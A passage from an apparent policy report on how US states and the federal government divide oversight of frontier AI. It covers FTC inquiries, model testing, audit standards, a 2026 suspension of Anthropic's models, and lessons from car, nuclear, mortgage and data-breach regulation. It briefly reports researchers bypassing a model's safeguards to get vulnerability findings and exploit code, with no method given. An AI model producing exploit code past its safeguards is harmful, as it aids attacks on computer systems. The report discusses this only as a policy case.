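The FTC has been doing much the same work. CBS News reported in October 2026 that the agency had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer-protection violations, and had reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios. The FTC did not need a new statute because it already had power over unfair or deceptive practices. State attorneys general have similar powers under their own laws, and these are stronger in one respect. The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first unfair or deceptive act unless the company broke a specific rule or order, while California can seek up to $2,500 for each violation.

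A subpoena gives a company more protection than an immediate order to stop selling a product, because the company can object and the FTC has to persuade a court before it can force the company to comply. This process takes time. The FTC's inquiry began in the summer, and the agency was still gathering testimony in late October.

The inquiry also depends on people close to the president. *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that the FTC's chairman helps lead the task force, which negotiates voluntary commitments with the companies that the FTC is investigating. If the chairman dropped the case for political reasons, a state attorney general could still pursue it. Voters in California, New York and Illinois elect their attorneys general separately from the governor. State attorneys general have political ambitions too, but all 50 are unlikely to have the same ones.

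### Testing models

Testing a model takes engineers, computing power and access to the model, ideally before its release. None of the three state laws gives officials a right to test unreleased models. CAISI also lacks this right and relies on agreements with companies. After a dispute with the government in June, Anthropic promised in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) to give federal testers computing power, staff to help them and earlier access to its most capable models. A state could ask for the same, though it has less to offer in return, or it could require access by law.

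A state team of 30 engineers at $400,000 each would cost $12 million a year, not counting computing costs. If six developers split this equally, each would pay $2 million, which is 0.4% of revenue for the smallest company that the frontier laws count as large. New York would need to change its law first, because its fees fund the existing program, which does not include testing.

Hiring outside experts would be quicker. Before releasing its Fable 5 model, Anthropic had private organizations and the American and British governments attack the model's safeguards for thousands of hours. A state could pay one of those private organizations to run tests and report the results. But some testers may need a company's goodwill to get access to its next model, which could make them reluctant to embarrass it. A law requiring companies to give testers access would reduce that problem. The state would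 still need a few engineers of its own who can tell a thorough test from a superficial one.

Having each state test every model would be wasteful. Several states could hire one testing organization together, or use CAISI's results if CAISI started publishing again or shared them in confidence. A right to test would not protect the public without enough testers to use it. The Institute for Security and Technology makes this point about a proposal for mandatory CAISI evaluations. Under that proposal, CAISI could not block a release, and a company could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. A state would face the same staffing problem with a smaller pool of engineers to hire from.

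### Setting standards for auditors

Of the three states, only Illinois will require audits. The requirement starts in 2028, but the state has given no agency explicit power to set audit standards. The federal government has so far relied on promises. On 29 September 2026, Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX (which now owns xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, but Amazon and Microsoft did not.

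The accord has four parts, according to Deutscher (2026), in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*. Each company should have internal controls on its models, a dedicated team to manage them, an external auditor to check them and an independent board committee to oversee the team. The accord itself had no deadlines. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, lists the dates that the companies agreed with the task force on 3 December:

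- By 31 December 2026, each company is to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a timeline for its technical controls.
- By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and will "aim" to have the board committee meet to review compliance.

Under the accord, the companies should have auditors a year before Illinois's audit duty begins. But the accord sets no deadline for the auditors to finish, and a company that misses any of its dates breaks no law. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) report in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and that companies were already taking some of the steps. According to the accord, it may make sense to turn the steps into law "over time". Until that happens, this president, the next one or the companies can lose interest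 in the accord.

States could enforce parts of the accord. A promise becomes binding under California's SB 53 if the company writes it into its safety framework. An attorney general could also sue a company for deception if it told customers that an independent auditor had checked its controls when none had. Neither route would let a state enforce the whole accord, because a company can leave a promise out of its framework and say little in public.

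Someone also has to decide what the auditors should look for. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that the three companies plan to launch their own standards body by early 2027, without government oversight. If the industry's standards are the only ones in wide use when Illinois's audits begin, a court could treat them as the "generally accepted auditing standards" that Illinois law requires. An agency with rulemaking power could study the industry's standards, adopt the good parts and add what is missing. One federal agency would do this more efficiently than several states, because auditors would need to learn only one set of rules, but no federal agency has clear authority to do it yet.

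### Classified threats

To find out whether a model could help someone build a nuclear weapon, testers need to know which facts about nuclear weapons are secret. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the country's warheads, has worked with Anthropic on such tests since 2024. An executive order of 2 June 2026 called for a voluntary program, led by the National Security Agency (NSA), to test models for cyberattack risks before release. The NSA may also know which foreign hackers are trying to get a particular model, and how.

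A state cannot by itself supervise the companies that train frontier models. The federal government gives some state officials security clearances, for example to help protect elections, but it decides which officials get them and what information they can see. States can still act on a warning. If the NSA told a state that a group was using a stolen model to attack water systems, the state's emergency office could help local utilities disconnect their pumps from the internet.

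Federal secrecy also makes it hard for states to know which testing they can leave to the federal government. The administration reviewed its model-testing framework with the main developers but refused to release it. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology (Fortune, August 2026). A coalition asked Trump to publish the framework (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). Officials could publish the kinds of danger they test for without revealing the test questions or results. States could then see where their own tests would add something.

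### Stopping a release

In June 2026, the federal government showed that it could take a frontier model off the market. Anthropic had released two versions of the same model on 9 June. Claude Fable 5 was for general use, while Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was for a small group of trusted partners who defend computer systems. Amazon researchers then got Fable 5 to identify software flaws despite its safeguards. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw.

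The government learned of the researchers' report and acted that Friday. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic says it received the order at 5:21 p.m. and the letter did not explain the security concern in any detail. Lutnick ordered the company to get a license before letting any foreign national, including its own foreign employees in the United States, use either model. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it turned both models off for everyone.

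Two weeks later, Lutnick let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some trusted American organizations. The government lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day, 19 days after the order. By then, Anthropic had trained a new safety filter, which it says blocks the Amazon researchers' technique more than 99% of the time but flags harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic also says that CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

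It is unclear whether the order prevented any harm. Anthropic says that less capable models already on the market could find the same flaws and produce the same exploit. Anthropic has an interest in saying so, but the government had published neither the order nor its reasons when Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* examined the case. Just Security also notes speculation that the administration was targeting Anthropic, which the Department of War had designated a supply-chain risk in February. Published reasons would have helped outsiders judge whether that speculation was true.

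The legal basis was doubtful too. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the department had never before treated an AI model itself, as opposed to its weights or code, as controlled technology. The department also treated using a model over the internet as an export, although it had issued three opinions since 2009 that remote use of cloud software is not an export. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests it did not already have that power. A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. The 2018 export-control statute makes such challenges harder because it exempts most export-control decisions from the usual rules on public notice and court review.

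A national government can therefore act within days of learning about a problem, but this one did so without first giving the company a chance to respond. Its policy was also unstable. Trump postponed signing an AI order because he had concerns about it, then signed a similar one less than two weeks later, on 2 June (O'Brien, 2026, *Trump killed his own AI order*). Ten days after that, his commerce secretary took a step much more drastic than anything in the voluntary program. When OpenAI was ready to release GPT-5.6 later in June, the government asked it to start with a small group of vetted partners, and it agreed (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). That request wasn't based on a published standard either.

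Bullock sees the episode as a reason for Congress to create a proper process before the next emergency. Anthropic also says it wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases, under a statute with clear and fair procedures. Bills in Congress would give federal officials clearer emergency powers.

A state could not have done what Lutnick did. It would probably not have known about the problem, because the three frontier laws do not require companies to report a harmless demonstration that someone can bypass a model's safeguards. Even if it had known, its attorney general would have had to persuade a judge that the release broke an existing law. A court order might have come within days, but it would probably have applied only in that state, so if California had obtained one, a hacker in Nevada could still have used the model against a hospital in Los Angeles.

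States have gained a say over releases in one unusual case. OpenAI began as a charity, and state attorneys general supervise charities. In October 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware let OpenAI restructure its business on several conditions, including that a safety committee of its nonprofit parent can halt a release. The committee holds that power rather than the states, and most other developers have no charity in charge of them. Still, the attorneys general negotiated a safeguard that no frontier safety law contains.

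### Alone, together or not at all

| Task | How far a state can go | What it would need |
|---|---|---|
| Reading reports and investigating | Alone | A few technical analysts, and definitions that cover stolen weights and near misses |
| Testing for risks that are not classified | Best shared with other states or CAISI | A legal right of access, money and independent testers |
| Setting audit standards | Alone for its own law, but better shared | An agency with rulemaking power |
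| Handling classified threats | Only in support of federal agencies | Clearances and timely warnings |
| Stopping a release | At most within its own borders | A new statute and a quick hearing before a judge |

Bullock is right about the last two tasks, because states lack intelligence agencies and national authority, and no plausible state budget would make up for that. The argument is weakest for reading reports, which a state can do with a small staff. If Congress gave that work to CAISI at its present size and ended the states' role, fewer people might be checking on the companies than there are now.

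## What happened when other industries faced the same choice?

Congress and federal agencies have divided authority with the states in several ways. They let California set stricter rules for cars, kept nuclear safety under federal control, exempted national banks from state lending laws, and left most rules on data-breach notices to the states. Researchers have measured some of the results.

### Car emissions

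The Clean Air Act bars states from setting emission standards for new cars. It makes an exception for California, which had started regulating tailpipes before Congress did. California can ask the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) for a waiver, and the agency must grant it unless it finds that:

- California acted arbitrarily in deciding that its standards, taken together, protect health at least as well as the federal ones
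- California does not need its own standards to deal with "compelling and extraordinary conditions", such as the smog in Los Angeles
- the standards give carmakers too little time to develop the technology at a reasonable cost.

Other states cannot write their own car emissions standards, but since 1977 they have been able to adopt California's instead of the federal ones if they copy them exactly and give carmakers two years' notice. Congress chose this arrangement because California's air was unusually bad and carmakers feared having to build a different version of each car for every state.

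The economist Mark Jacobsen and colleagues found in 2023 that pollution per mile from new American cars had fallen by more than 99% since 1967, and that emission standards caused most of the fall. They did not isolate California's contribution, but the state often moved first. Starting with the 1988 model year, it required cars to have computers that detect faulty pollution controls, and federal rules required similar equipment nationwide by 1996.

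Carmakers have dealt with separate federal and California emissions standards for more than fifty years, often by building one car that meets both. California's plan to end sales of new gasoline cars by 2035 was harder to handle this way, because a company can fit a better filter to every car but can't make people in other states buy electric ones.

Toyota, General Motors and other carmakers lobbied against California's plan, and Congress revoked the state's authority to carry it out in 2025, according to *US judge bars EPA effort to send California vehicle emissions rules* (Shepardson, 2026). Congress used the Congressional Review Act, which lets the Senate cancel a federal agency's rule by a simple majority instead of the 60 votes most bills need. California's lawsuit over that vote was still pending in September 2026.

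In June 2026, the EPA said that four more waivers should have gone to Congress, including one from 2009. The act generally covers rules but not orders, and the EPA had reclassified the waivers as rules (Mindock, 2026, *A federal judge just suggested that EPA's Zeldin may have misled Congress*). The agency argued that the act allows Congress to review waivers and keeps courts out of the matter (Law360, *EPA Says Calif. Can't Stop Congress From Reviewing Waivers*). On 2 September, Judge Beryl Howell temporarily blocked the EPA's plan after finding that California would probably win. If Congress canceled the waivers, a later president could not easily restore them, because the act bars an agency from reissuing substantially the same rule without a new law.

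Congress could copy the waiver for frontier AI by allowing one federal standard and one stricter state standard, so that no developer faced more than two. But a laboratory can measure a car's emissions in grams per mile, and nobody has a comparable measure of catastrophic risk. Carmakers can ship different cars to different states, while a developer would probably train one model to meet the stricter standard. A state that needs a federal agency's permission can also lose it when a hostile administration takes office.

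### Nuclear power

Congress divided authority over nuclear power by subject. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 let private companies run reactors under federal licenses. States kept their usual control over electricity, including the authority to decide whether they need another power plant, what kind to build, where to put it and what customers pay.

In 1976, California barred new nuclear plants until the federal government had approved a proven way to dispose of spent fuel permanently. Two utilities challenged the law in *Pacific Gas and Electric v. State Energy Commission* (1983), the case in which the Supreme Court accepted that California's concern was economic. The Court rejected three arguments:

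- *The law was a safety rule in disguise.* The Court agreed that a state could not ban plants out of fear of radiation. But if a plant ran out of room for spent fuel, it might have to close, and customers would have paid for a plant they could not use.
- *It contradicted the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which was still licensing plants.* A license meant that a plant was safe enough to build. It did not oblige a state to consider the plant a good investment.
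- *It frustrated Congress's aim of promoting nuclear power.* Congress had not wanted to promote it at all costs, and had left the economic choice to the states.

The justices declined to look for the legislators' true motives, so a legislature worried about radiation could pass a law on economic grounds. But in 2013, a federal appeals court struck down Vermont laws that required the legislature's approval for a nuclear plant to keep operating, because it found that legislators had acted out of concern about radiation.

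Federal control of nuclear safety did not end liability under state law. An Oklahoma jury awarded $10 million in punitive damages over a worker's contamination with plutonium, and in *Silkwood v. Kerr-McGee* (1984) the Supreme Court held that federal law did not bar such an award.

The effect of California's ban is hard to measure. No company has started building a nuclear power plant in the state since 1976, but very few have done so elsewhere in the country, mainly because of the cost. The safety record of federal regulation is clearer. The worst accident at an American nuclear power plant, at Three Mile Island in 1979, happened when only the federal government regulated nuclear safety. It released little radiation, and the NRC tightened its rules afterward.

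States gave up control of nuclear safety to a federal agency with the means to regulate it. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission reviews a reactor before it operates, keeps inspectors at every plant and can order a shutdown. Its 2024 budget was about $940 million, more than 60 times what CAISI, the federal center that tests AI models, received in 2026.

A similar division for AI would let a state refuse a data center because of its effect on electricity bills, while a federal agency decided whether models were safe. But the state would have less power to protect its residents from AI than from nuclear plants, because keeping out a reactor avoids most of its risks, while residents would still be exposed to models trained in other states.

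### Mortgage lending

In the years before the 2008 financial crisis, many lenders made expensive home loans to people who could not afford them. Some loans penalized borrowers for repaying early, and some required a single large payment at the end. Congress did not act, and states and cities passed their own laws, according to *Federal Preemption and Consumer Financial Protection* (Engel and McCoy, 2012). These laws restricted these loan terms or required lenders to check whether borrowers could repay.

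In January 2004, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, exempted them from most state laws on mortgage lending. OCC (2004) argued that multiple unpredictable state laws raised costs, which banks had to absorb, pass on to customers or avoid by dropping products. Trade groups now give much the same reason for preempting state AI laws.

The OCC replaced the state laws with a federal standard. It barred banks from making consumer loans based mainly on what the borrower's home would bring in a foreclosure, and from using unfair or deceptive practices. OCC's *Bank Activities and Operations; Real Estate Lending and Appraisals* (2004) records that consumer groups told the agency this was too weak. The new rules also left some doubt about which state consumer laws still applied. In *OCC Preemption Rules* (2006), the Government Accountability Office, which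 audits federal agencies for Congress, urged the OCC to clarify this.

Independent mortgage companies still had to obey state law, which gave researchers a comparison group. In *The Preemption Effect*, Ding, Quercia and colleagues (2010) examined about 1.1 million loans made from 2002 to 2006. They counted a loan as a default if it fell 90 days behind between December 2006 and December 2008, and adjusted for differences such as credit scores and house prices. They compared other loans with those national banks made in states without strong lending laws.

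For fixed-rate refinancing loans, the calculation works as follows:

1. Before the 2004 rule, the odds of default on national banks' loans in states with strong laws were 0.65 times the benchmark. Afterward, they were about 0.86 times the benchmark, an increase of 32%.
2. Some of that increase came from changes in the market. Among independent companies in the same states, the odds rose by about 10% relative to the benchmark.
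3. Dividing 1.32 by 1.10 gives 1.20, so preemption raised the odds of default by about 20%.

About 12% of fixed-rate refinancing loans in the sample defaulted. Raising the odds by 20% would turn 12% into about 14%.

The 2010 report found almost no effect on adjustable-rate refinancing loans and none on home-purchase loans, which state laws restricted less. But the journal version, *The Impact of Federal Preemption of State Antipredatory Lending Laws* (Ding, Quercia and colleagues, 2012), describes the results as most robust for adjustable-rate refinancing loans. Both versions found that preemption increased risk, but they differ on which loans it affected, which is a reason not to rely on the 20% figure.

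The sample is also limited to loans that lenders had sold to investors and that were still outstanding in December 2006, so it misses earlier defaults. Some banks switched to national charters after the rule, so part of the increase may come from riskier lenders becoming national banks, though the switching could itself be an effect of preemption.

*Deregulation, Competition and the Race to the Bottom*, a 2015 draft by Di Maggio, Kermani and Korgaonkar, compared national banks with other lenders in the same county and month, in states with lending laws. After the rule, national banks became about 14% more likely than other lenders to charge penalties for early repayment. About 30% of loans in the sample had these penalties.

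The draft also found that preemption affected lenders it did not exempt. Where national banks had a large share of the market, their rivals turned to risky loan features that state law still allowed, such as letting borrowers pay only interest at first. The rivals' loans became 3.5% more likely to default in the more competitive counties. The published article, *Partial deregulation and competition* (Di Maggio, Kermani and Korgaonkar, 2019), reports the same pattern and adds that rivals attracted borrowers with low introductory rates.

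Preemption was still a minor cause of the crisis. The draft attributes only about 10% of the growth in predatory features to preemption's direct effect on national banks. John Dugan, who headed the OCC, made a stronger defense in his testimony to the commission that investigated the crisis (*Statement of John C. Dugan*, 2010). National banks and their subsidiaries made only 12% of non-prime mortgages, the riskier part of the market, from 2005 through 2007. If preemption had raised defaults on all of those loans by a sixth, as in the change from 12% to 14%, total non-prime defaults would have risen by about 2%, not counting any effect on rivals.

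Dugan's figures also count against the states. Lenders subject to state law made 72% of non-prime mortgages, and those subject only to state law made the worst ones. States had the authority to stop these loans and mostly did not. Ding and colleagues found that only 20 states and the District of Columbia had strong lending laws before 2007. Eight other states copied a federal law that covered almost no mortgages, several of them to block stricter rules that cities had passed.

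The commission's chairman, Phil Angelides, told the regulators, "You tied the hands of the states and then you sat on your hands," according to Medill (2010). Congress partly agreed, and in 2010 it narrowed the OCC's power to preempt state consumer laws and created a new federal agency to protect borrowers.

The dispute returned in May 2026, when the OCC declared that federal law preempts state laws requiring banks to pay interest on escrow accounts, which hold homeowners' money for taxes and insurance (OCC's *Preemption Determination on State Interest-on-Escrow Laws* (2026)). Ten states sued in August (Nguyen's *AG Rayfield Sues to Block Trump Administration's Lawless Handout to Big Banks* (2026)). By October, the OCC was trying to have the case dismissed or moved to another court.

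The mortgage case suggests that replacing state AI rules with a weaker federal one could do harm, even if an experienced federal agency enforced it. The effect on rivals would matter most if Congress exempted some developers and not others. Researchers could detect the damage in mortgages within a few years because defaults are common enough to count, but they could not do the same for catastrophic risk from AI.

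### Data breaches and health records

The United States has no general federal law that requires companies to tell people when criminals obtain their personal data. A California law requiring this took effect in 2003. In the fall of 2004, the data broker ChoicePoint discovered that it had sold personal records to criminals posing as customers. In February 2005, it notified roughly 35,000 Californians, and then more than 100,000 people elsewhere after other states complained. By 2018, every state had a law requiring companies to notify people of data breaches.

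Which of these laws applies generally depends on where the affected person lives, so one breach can trigger 50 of them. Deadlines and definitions of personal data differ, and many states also require a report to the attorney general. A company can use the strictest deadline for everyone, but it still needs lawyers to check the details of each law. Congress has considered a national law many times since 2005 but has not passed one, partly because members disagree about whether it should override stricter state laws.

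Sasha Romanosky and colleagues compared states before and after they adopted breach notification laws, using reports of identity theft to the FTC from 2002 to 2009. They found that the laws reduced identity theft from data breaches by about 6%. The true effect could be larger, because a notice may lead more victims to discover and report the crime.

Data breach notices are the closest match for the incident reports that frontier AI laws require. Other states copied California in both cases, and a company can send nearly the same text to each state. But people who receive a breach notice know to watch their bank accounts, while frontier incident reports go to officials in confidence, so their benefit depends more on whether those officials can act on them.

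The federal privacy rule under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act, which most health providers have had to follow since 2003, sets minimum protections and leaves stricter state laws in force. Some of those laws seem to have done harm. The economists Amalia Miller and Catherine Tucker found in 2009 that state limits on sharing patients' information reduced hospitals' adoption of electronic records by more than 24%. Electronic records are less useful to a hospital if it can't exchange them with others.

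In 2011, Miller and Tucker found that a 10% increase in births at hospitals with electronic records was associated with 16 fewer newborn deaths per 100,000 births. Strict state privacy laws may therefore have led to more newborn deaths by slowing the adoption of electronic records.

This is the best evidence here against letting states exceed a federal standard. It is as much about strict rules as about state rules, since a federal law with the same limits would have caused the same problem everywhere. But a federal ceiling set at the right level would have prevented the harm, which a federal floor could not have done. A state that made it too hard for hospitals to use AI could do similar damage.

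### How to compare these cases with AI

| Case | Division of authority | Federal regulator | Measured result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car emissions | Federal standard, or California's for states that choose it | Strong, with a measurable standard | Pollution per mile from new cars down more than 99% |
| Nuclear power | Federal control of safety, state control of economics | Strong, with power to license and shut down plants | Effect of California's ban unclear |
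| Mortgages, 2004–2010 | Federal ceiling for national banks only | Experienced, but with a looser standard than many states | More risky loans, and probably more defaults |
| Data breaches | State laws, with no general federal law | None for most companies | About 6% less identity theft from breaches |
| Health privacy | Federal floor with stricter state laws above it | Present | Slower adoption of electronic records in strict states |

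Federal limits on how strict state rules can be have worked better when a capable agency enforced an adequate standard. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had the capacity and an adequate standard, while the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency had examiners but a weak rule. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation so far has neither the power to make rules for developers nor the staff to enforce them.

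Companies managed to comply with two sets of standards for cars and fifty for data breach notices, though at some cost. These examples give more reason to expect that AI companies could cope with differing rules on what they publish or report than with differing rules on how they train a model. States acted before Congress on cars, predatory loans and breach notices, but the federal government acted first on nuclear power, which grew out of a secret weapons program.

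Both sides of the preemption debate can choose an industry that supports their conclusion. Opponents can cite mortgages, and supporters can cite health records or aircraft. The Federal Aviation Administration approves each airliner's design for the whole country, states set no safety standards, and flying is very safe. Federal control can still fail, as it did when the agency approved Boeing's 737 MAX, two of which crashed, killing 346 people. Studies are also more common where states differ, because researchers can compare them, so the successes of uniform federal rules may be underrepresented.

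A fairer method is to decide which features matter before choosing a comparison. If the important features are whether a company can vary its product by state and whether failures harm people elsewhere, a frontier model resembles an airliner more than a mortgage. But the Federal Aviation Administration can refuse to certify an unsafe design and has decades of crash investigations to learn from. No federal agency has comparable authority or evidence for AI.

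## Can the president override state AI laws without Congress?

The president cannot repeal a state law. An executive order is an instruction to federal agencies, and it overrides state law only if the Constitution or an act of Congress gives the president that power. In 1952, the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize steel mills during the Korean War without that power. It applied the same principle to the states in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008). President George W. Bush had told state courts to reconsider the cases of some Mexican prisoners, as an international court had required. The Supreme Court ruled that Texas could refuse because Congress had never made the international court's judgments binding in American law.

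Executive Order 14365, which President Trump signed on 11 December 2025, cites no statute that lets the president set aside state AI laws. In the order, published as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), Trump accepts that the administration must work with Congress to get a national standard. Until one exists, the order directs agencies to use their existing powers against the "most onerous and excessive" state laws.

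### The administration's reasons

Trump argues that the United States is in a race with its adversaries for supremacy in AI, that winning will strengthen its security and economy, and that American companies can win only if they are free of cumbersome regulation. The order makes three complaints about state laws:

- They create a patchwork of 50 sets of rules, which is especially hard on start-ups.
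- They increasingly require companies to build ideological bias into their models. The example is Colorado's 2024 act, which Trump said might force models to give false results to avoid affecting protected groups differently.
- Some of them regulate conduct outside the state and so interfere with interstate commerce.

The White House said that state legislators had introduced more than 1,000 AI bills, according to HSToday's *White House Issues Executive Order to Establish National Framework for Artificial Intelligence*. Most such bills never pass. On bias, Trump's AI adviser David Sacks wrote that models should not have to "alter truthful output to comply with DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion), quoted in Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026).

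The third complaint is the most serious, because a state's rule on training can bind a company whose customers in other states had no vote on it. Supporters of the order can add that Congress may take years to act, and that companies will not recover what they spend complying with a bad state law in the meantime. But if the administration got rid of a state safety law before Congress acted, no federal law would replace most of the duties that law imposed.

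The agencies have been slow to carry out the order.

| Task | Deadline | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Attorney general creates a task force to sue states | 10 January 2026 | Created on 9 January |
| Commerce Department lists onerous state laws | 11 March 2026 | Apparently unpublished |
| Commerce Department sets AI conditions on leftover broadband money | 11 March 2026 | Not set |
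| FTC explains when federal law preempts state AI laws | 11 March 2026 | Proposed on 1 July, not final |
| Federal Communications Commission considers a disclosure standard that would preempt state ones | 90 days after Commerce's list | Apparently not triggered |
| White House advisers recommend a preemption law | None | Framework published on 20 March |

### Suing the states

Lawsuits are the most conventional of these tools because a judge decides whether the state law is valid. In the Department of Justice memo *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026), the attorney general gives the task force two specific arguments to use against state AI laws: that they interfere with interstate commerce in a way the Constitution forbids, and that federal regulations already override them. The task force can also challenge a law that is illegal for some other reason.

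Both specific grounds for challenging state laws have problems. There are few federal regulations on AI for a state law to conflict with. On interstate commerce, Notice & Comment's *Eliminating State Law “Obstruction” of National Artificial Intelligence Policy*, a legal blog post about a leaked draft of the order, argues that courts should refuse to hear many such cases if the Justice Department brings them. Companies that stand to lose money normally bring these cases. The Constitution gives Congress the power over interstate commerce, so letting the president sue when Congress has said nothing would move some of that power to the president. This objection may matter little in practice, because the department can support a company that has the right to sue.

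It has done so at least twice. In April 2026 it joined xAI's suit against Colorado, relying on equal protection rather than either of the grounds above. Cooper and colleagues note that the department's announcement did not mention the task force. Colorado replaced the act before any court ruled. In August the department backed xAI against Minnesota's ban on AI tools that make fake nude images of people (Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026)). It filed a statement of interest, which lets the government give its views without becoming a party.

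As of early December 2026, the task force does not appear to have won a ruling against any state AI law or challenged the frontier safety laws of California, New York or Illinois. The Justice Department has since set up a separate Super Intelligence Task Force, which coordinates criminal and civil enforcement involving AI, according to Dille (2026) in *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse*. On 3 December the Department of Justice (2026) announced guidance on how prosecutors will judge the compliance programs of companies that build or use AI.

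### The list of onerous laws

The Commerce Department's list would have no legal force of its own. The task force would use it to choose which laws to consider challenging, and it would determine which states lose broadband money. At a minimum, the list must cover laws that make models alter truthful outputs and laws that may unconstitutionally force companies to disclose information. California's SB 53 and AB 2013 are obvious candidates for the second group, though a federal judge has so far declined to block AB 2013.

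The department has not explained the delay, but it has reasons to hesitate. Colorado's 2024 act was the only state law the order named, and it no longer exists. A list would also give states something definite to challenge in court. And the department would have to decide whether AI laws in Republican states such as Texas and Utah were onerous too.

### Leftover broadband money

The 2021 infrastructure law gave $42.45 billion to the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment program, which pays for internet connections in places that lack them. After the Trump administration pushed states to choose cheaper projects, about $21 billion remained, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Some Remaining BEAD Funds to be Used on New Bidding Round* (2026). States had expected to spend it on related needs, such as modern 911 systems. Under the order, states with listed AI laws cannot have this money, "to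 the maximum extent allowed by Federal law", but they would keep their money for building networks.

No state appears to have lost money under this condition so far, but every state has had to wait. In June, Arielle Roth, who heads the Commerce Department agency that runs the program, told Congress that there was "no final decision" on the AI condition (Roll Call's *Billions in rural broadband funds still on hold* (2026)). In September her agency, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), put some of the $21 billion toward homes and businesses that the program had missed. It will issue guidance on other uses once it has a better idea of what this costs. The process includes up to 97 days to settle which places qualify, 90 for bidding and 90 for federal review (Broadband Breakfast's *More Non-Deployment Guidance Not Coming Soon, NTIA Says* (2026)), and could take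 until June 2027. By one estimate, it will cost $5.6 billion to $9.3 billion, which would leave roughly $12 billion to $15 billion that the AI condition could affect.

Keith (2026) reports in *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds* that senators from both parties have pressed for the guidance. Representative Doris Matsui, a California Democrat, objects to the condition itself because it makes her state choose between its AI laws and connecting rural communities. The penalty for regulating AI companies would fall on people who lack the internet access they need to use AI.

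### Is the broadband condition lawful?

Two Supreme Court cases set the main limits on the conditions Congress can attach to federal funding for states. In *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987), the Court upheld a law that withheld 5% of certain highway money from states that let people under 21 buy alcohol. The Court said that such spending must serve the general welfare, and that the condition must be clear, relate to the program, and not make states violate the Constitution. Congress also could not pressure states so heavily that it compelled them to accept. In *NFIB v. Sebelius* (2012), seven justices found that Congress had done so by threatening to take all of a state's Medicaid money if it refused to extend Medicaid to more people.

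Congress wrote the conditions in both cases, but the president wrote this one, so a court would first ask whether Congress authorized it. The administration's best argument is that the infrastructure law lets NTIA decide whether a state's proposed use of the money is in the public interest. But that is a judgment about how the state spends the money, and a state's law on chatbots or frontier models has no bearing on whether a new 911 system is worth buying. The Senate also rejected almost this exact condition in 2025, when it voted 99–1 to strike a moratorium that, according to Notice & Comment, used money from the same program as leverage. Courts give limited weight to proposals that Congress rejected, but that vote makes it hard to argue that Congress had already agreed to the idea. In 2018, the Ninth Circuit ruled against an order from Trump's first term withholding grants from cities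 that limited their cooperation with immigration officers, because Congress had not authorized the withholding.

The AI condition also raises a notice problem, because a state must be able to know the terms when it accepts federal money, and the government cannot surprise it with new ones later. States joined the program years before the order, and without Commerce's list they still cannot tell which AI laws would disqualify them. In February 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told senators that states would keep the leftover money, according to *Broadband Funding Advances, Digital Equity Returns*, a blog post by the consultancy Stateside. The administration could reply that it has not yet released this money, so it can still announce terms before states take it. Members of Congress dispute that in a letter (Office of Representative April McClain Delaney, 2026), arguing that the law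 requires NTIA to approve one final plan covering both construction and the leftover money. If they are right, the AI condition came too late for states whose plans NTIA has already approved.

The condition must also relate to the program. In *Dole* the link was direct, because the money was for roads and young people drove across state lines to drink. Roth told Congress that AI and broadband have a "symbiotic relationship", and the order claims that fragmented AI laws threaten both broadband projects and the AI services that depend on fast networks. That link is weak for most state AI laws, since requiring OpenAI to publish a safety framework, for example, does not raise the cost of laying cable in rural New Mexico. Still, courts have been lenient about this requirement, so a state would be unwise to rely on it alone.

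The administration has a better case that the money at stake is too small to compel states. Even the full $21 billion is about 0.7% of the roughly $3 trillion that the states together spend each year. South Dakota stood to lose less than 0.5% of its budget in *Dole*, while federal Medicaid money made up more than 10% of the average state's budget in *NFIB*. The remaining requirements are easy to meet, since broadband serves the general welfare and a state does not violate the Constitution by declining to regulate AI.

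The condition would therefore probably fail because Congress didn't authorize it, and possibly also because states lacked notice of it. Congress could fix both problems by writing a clear AI condition into a future grant program. The order also directs agencies to consider giving other grants only to states that promise not to enforce their AI laws while they receive the money. Agencies have more freedom to set terms in some of those programs, but they still need authority from Congress.

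A state might be able to accept federal money and dispute the terms. In November 2026, California accepted its broadband funding but said it still wanted to enforce its own rules on net neutrality and on phone companies' duty to serve everyone in their area, which other federal conditions threatened (Neenan, 2026, *California Accepts BEAD Funding, But Disputes Trump White House Conditions*). California had $1.4 billion at stake, and its objections did not persuade the federal agency (Neenan, 2026, *NTIA Not Swayed by California Public Utility Letter on BEAD Conditions*).

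### Can the FTC preempt state AI laws?

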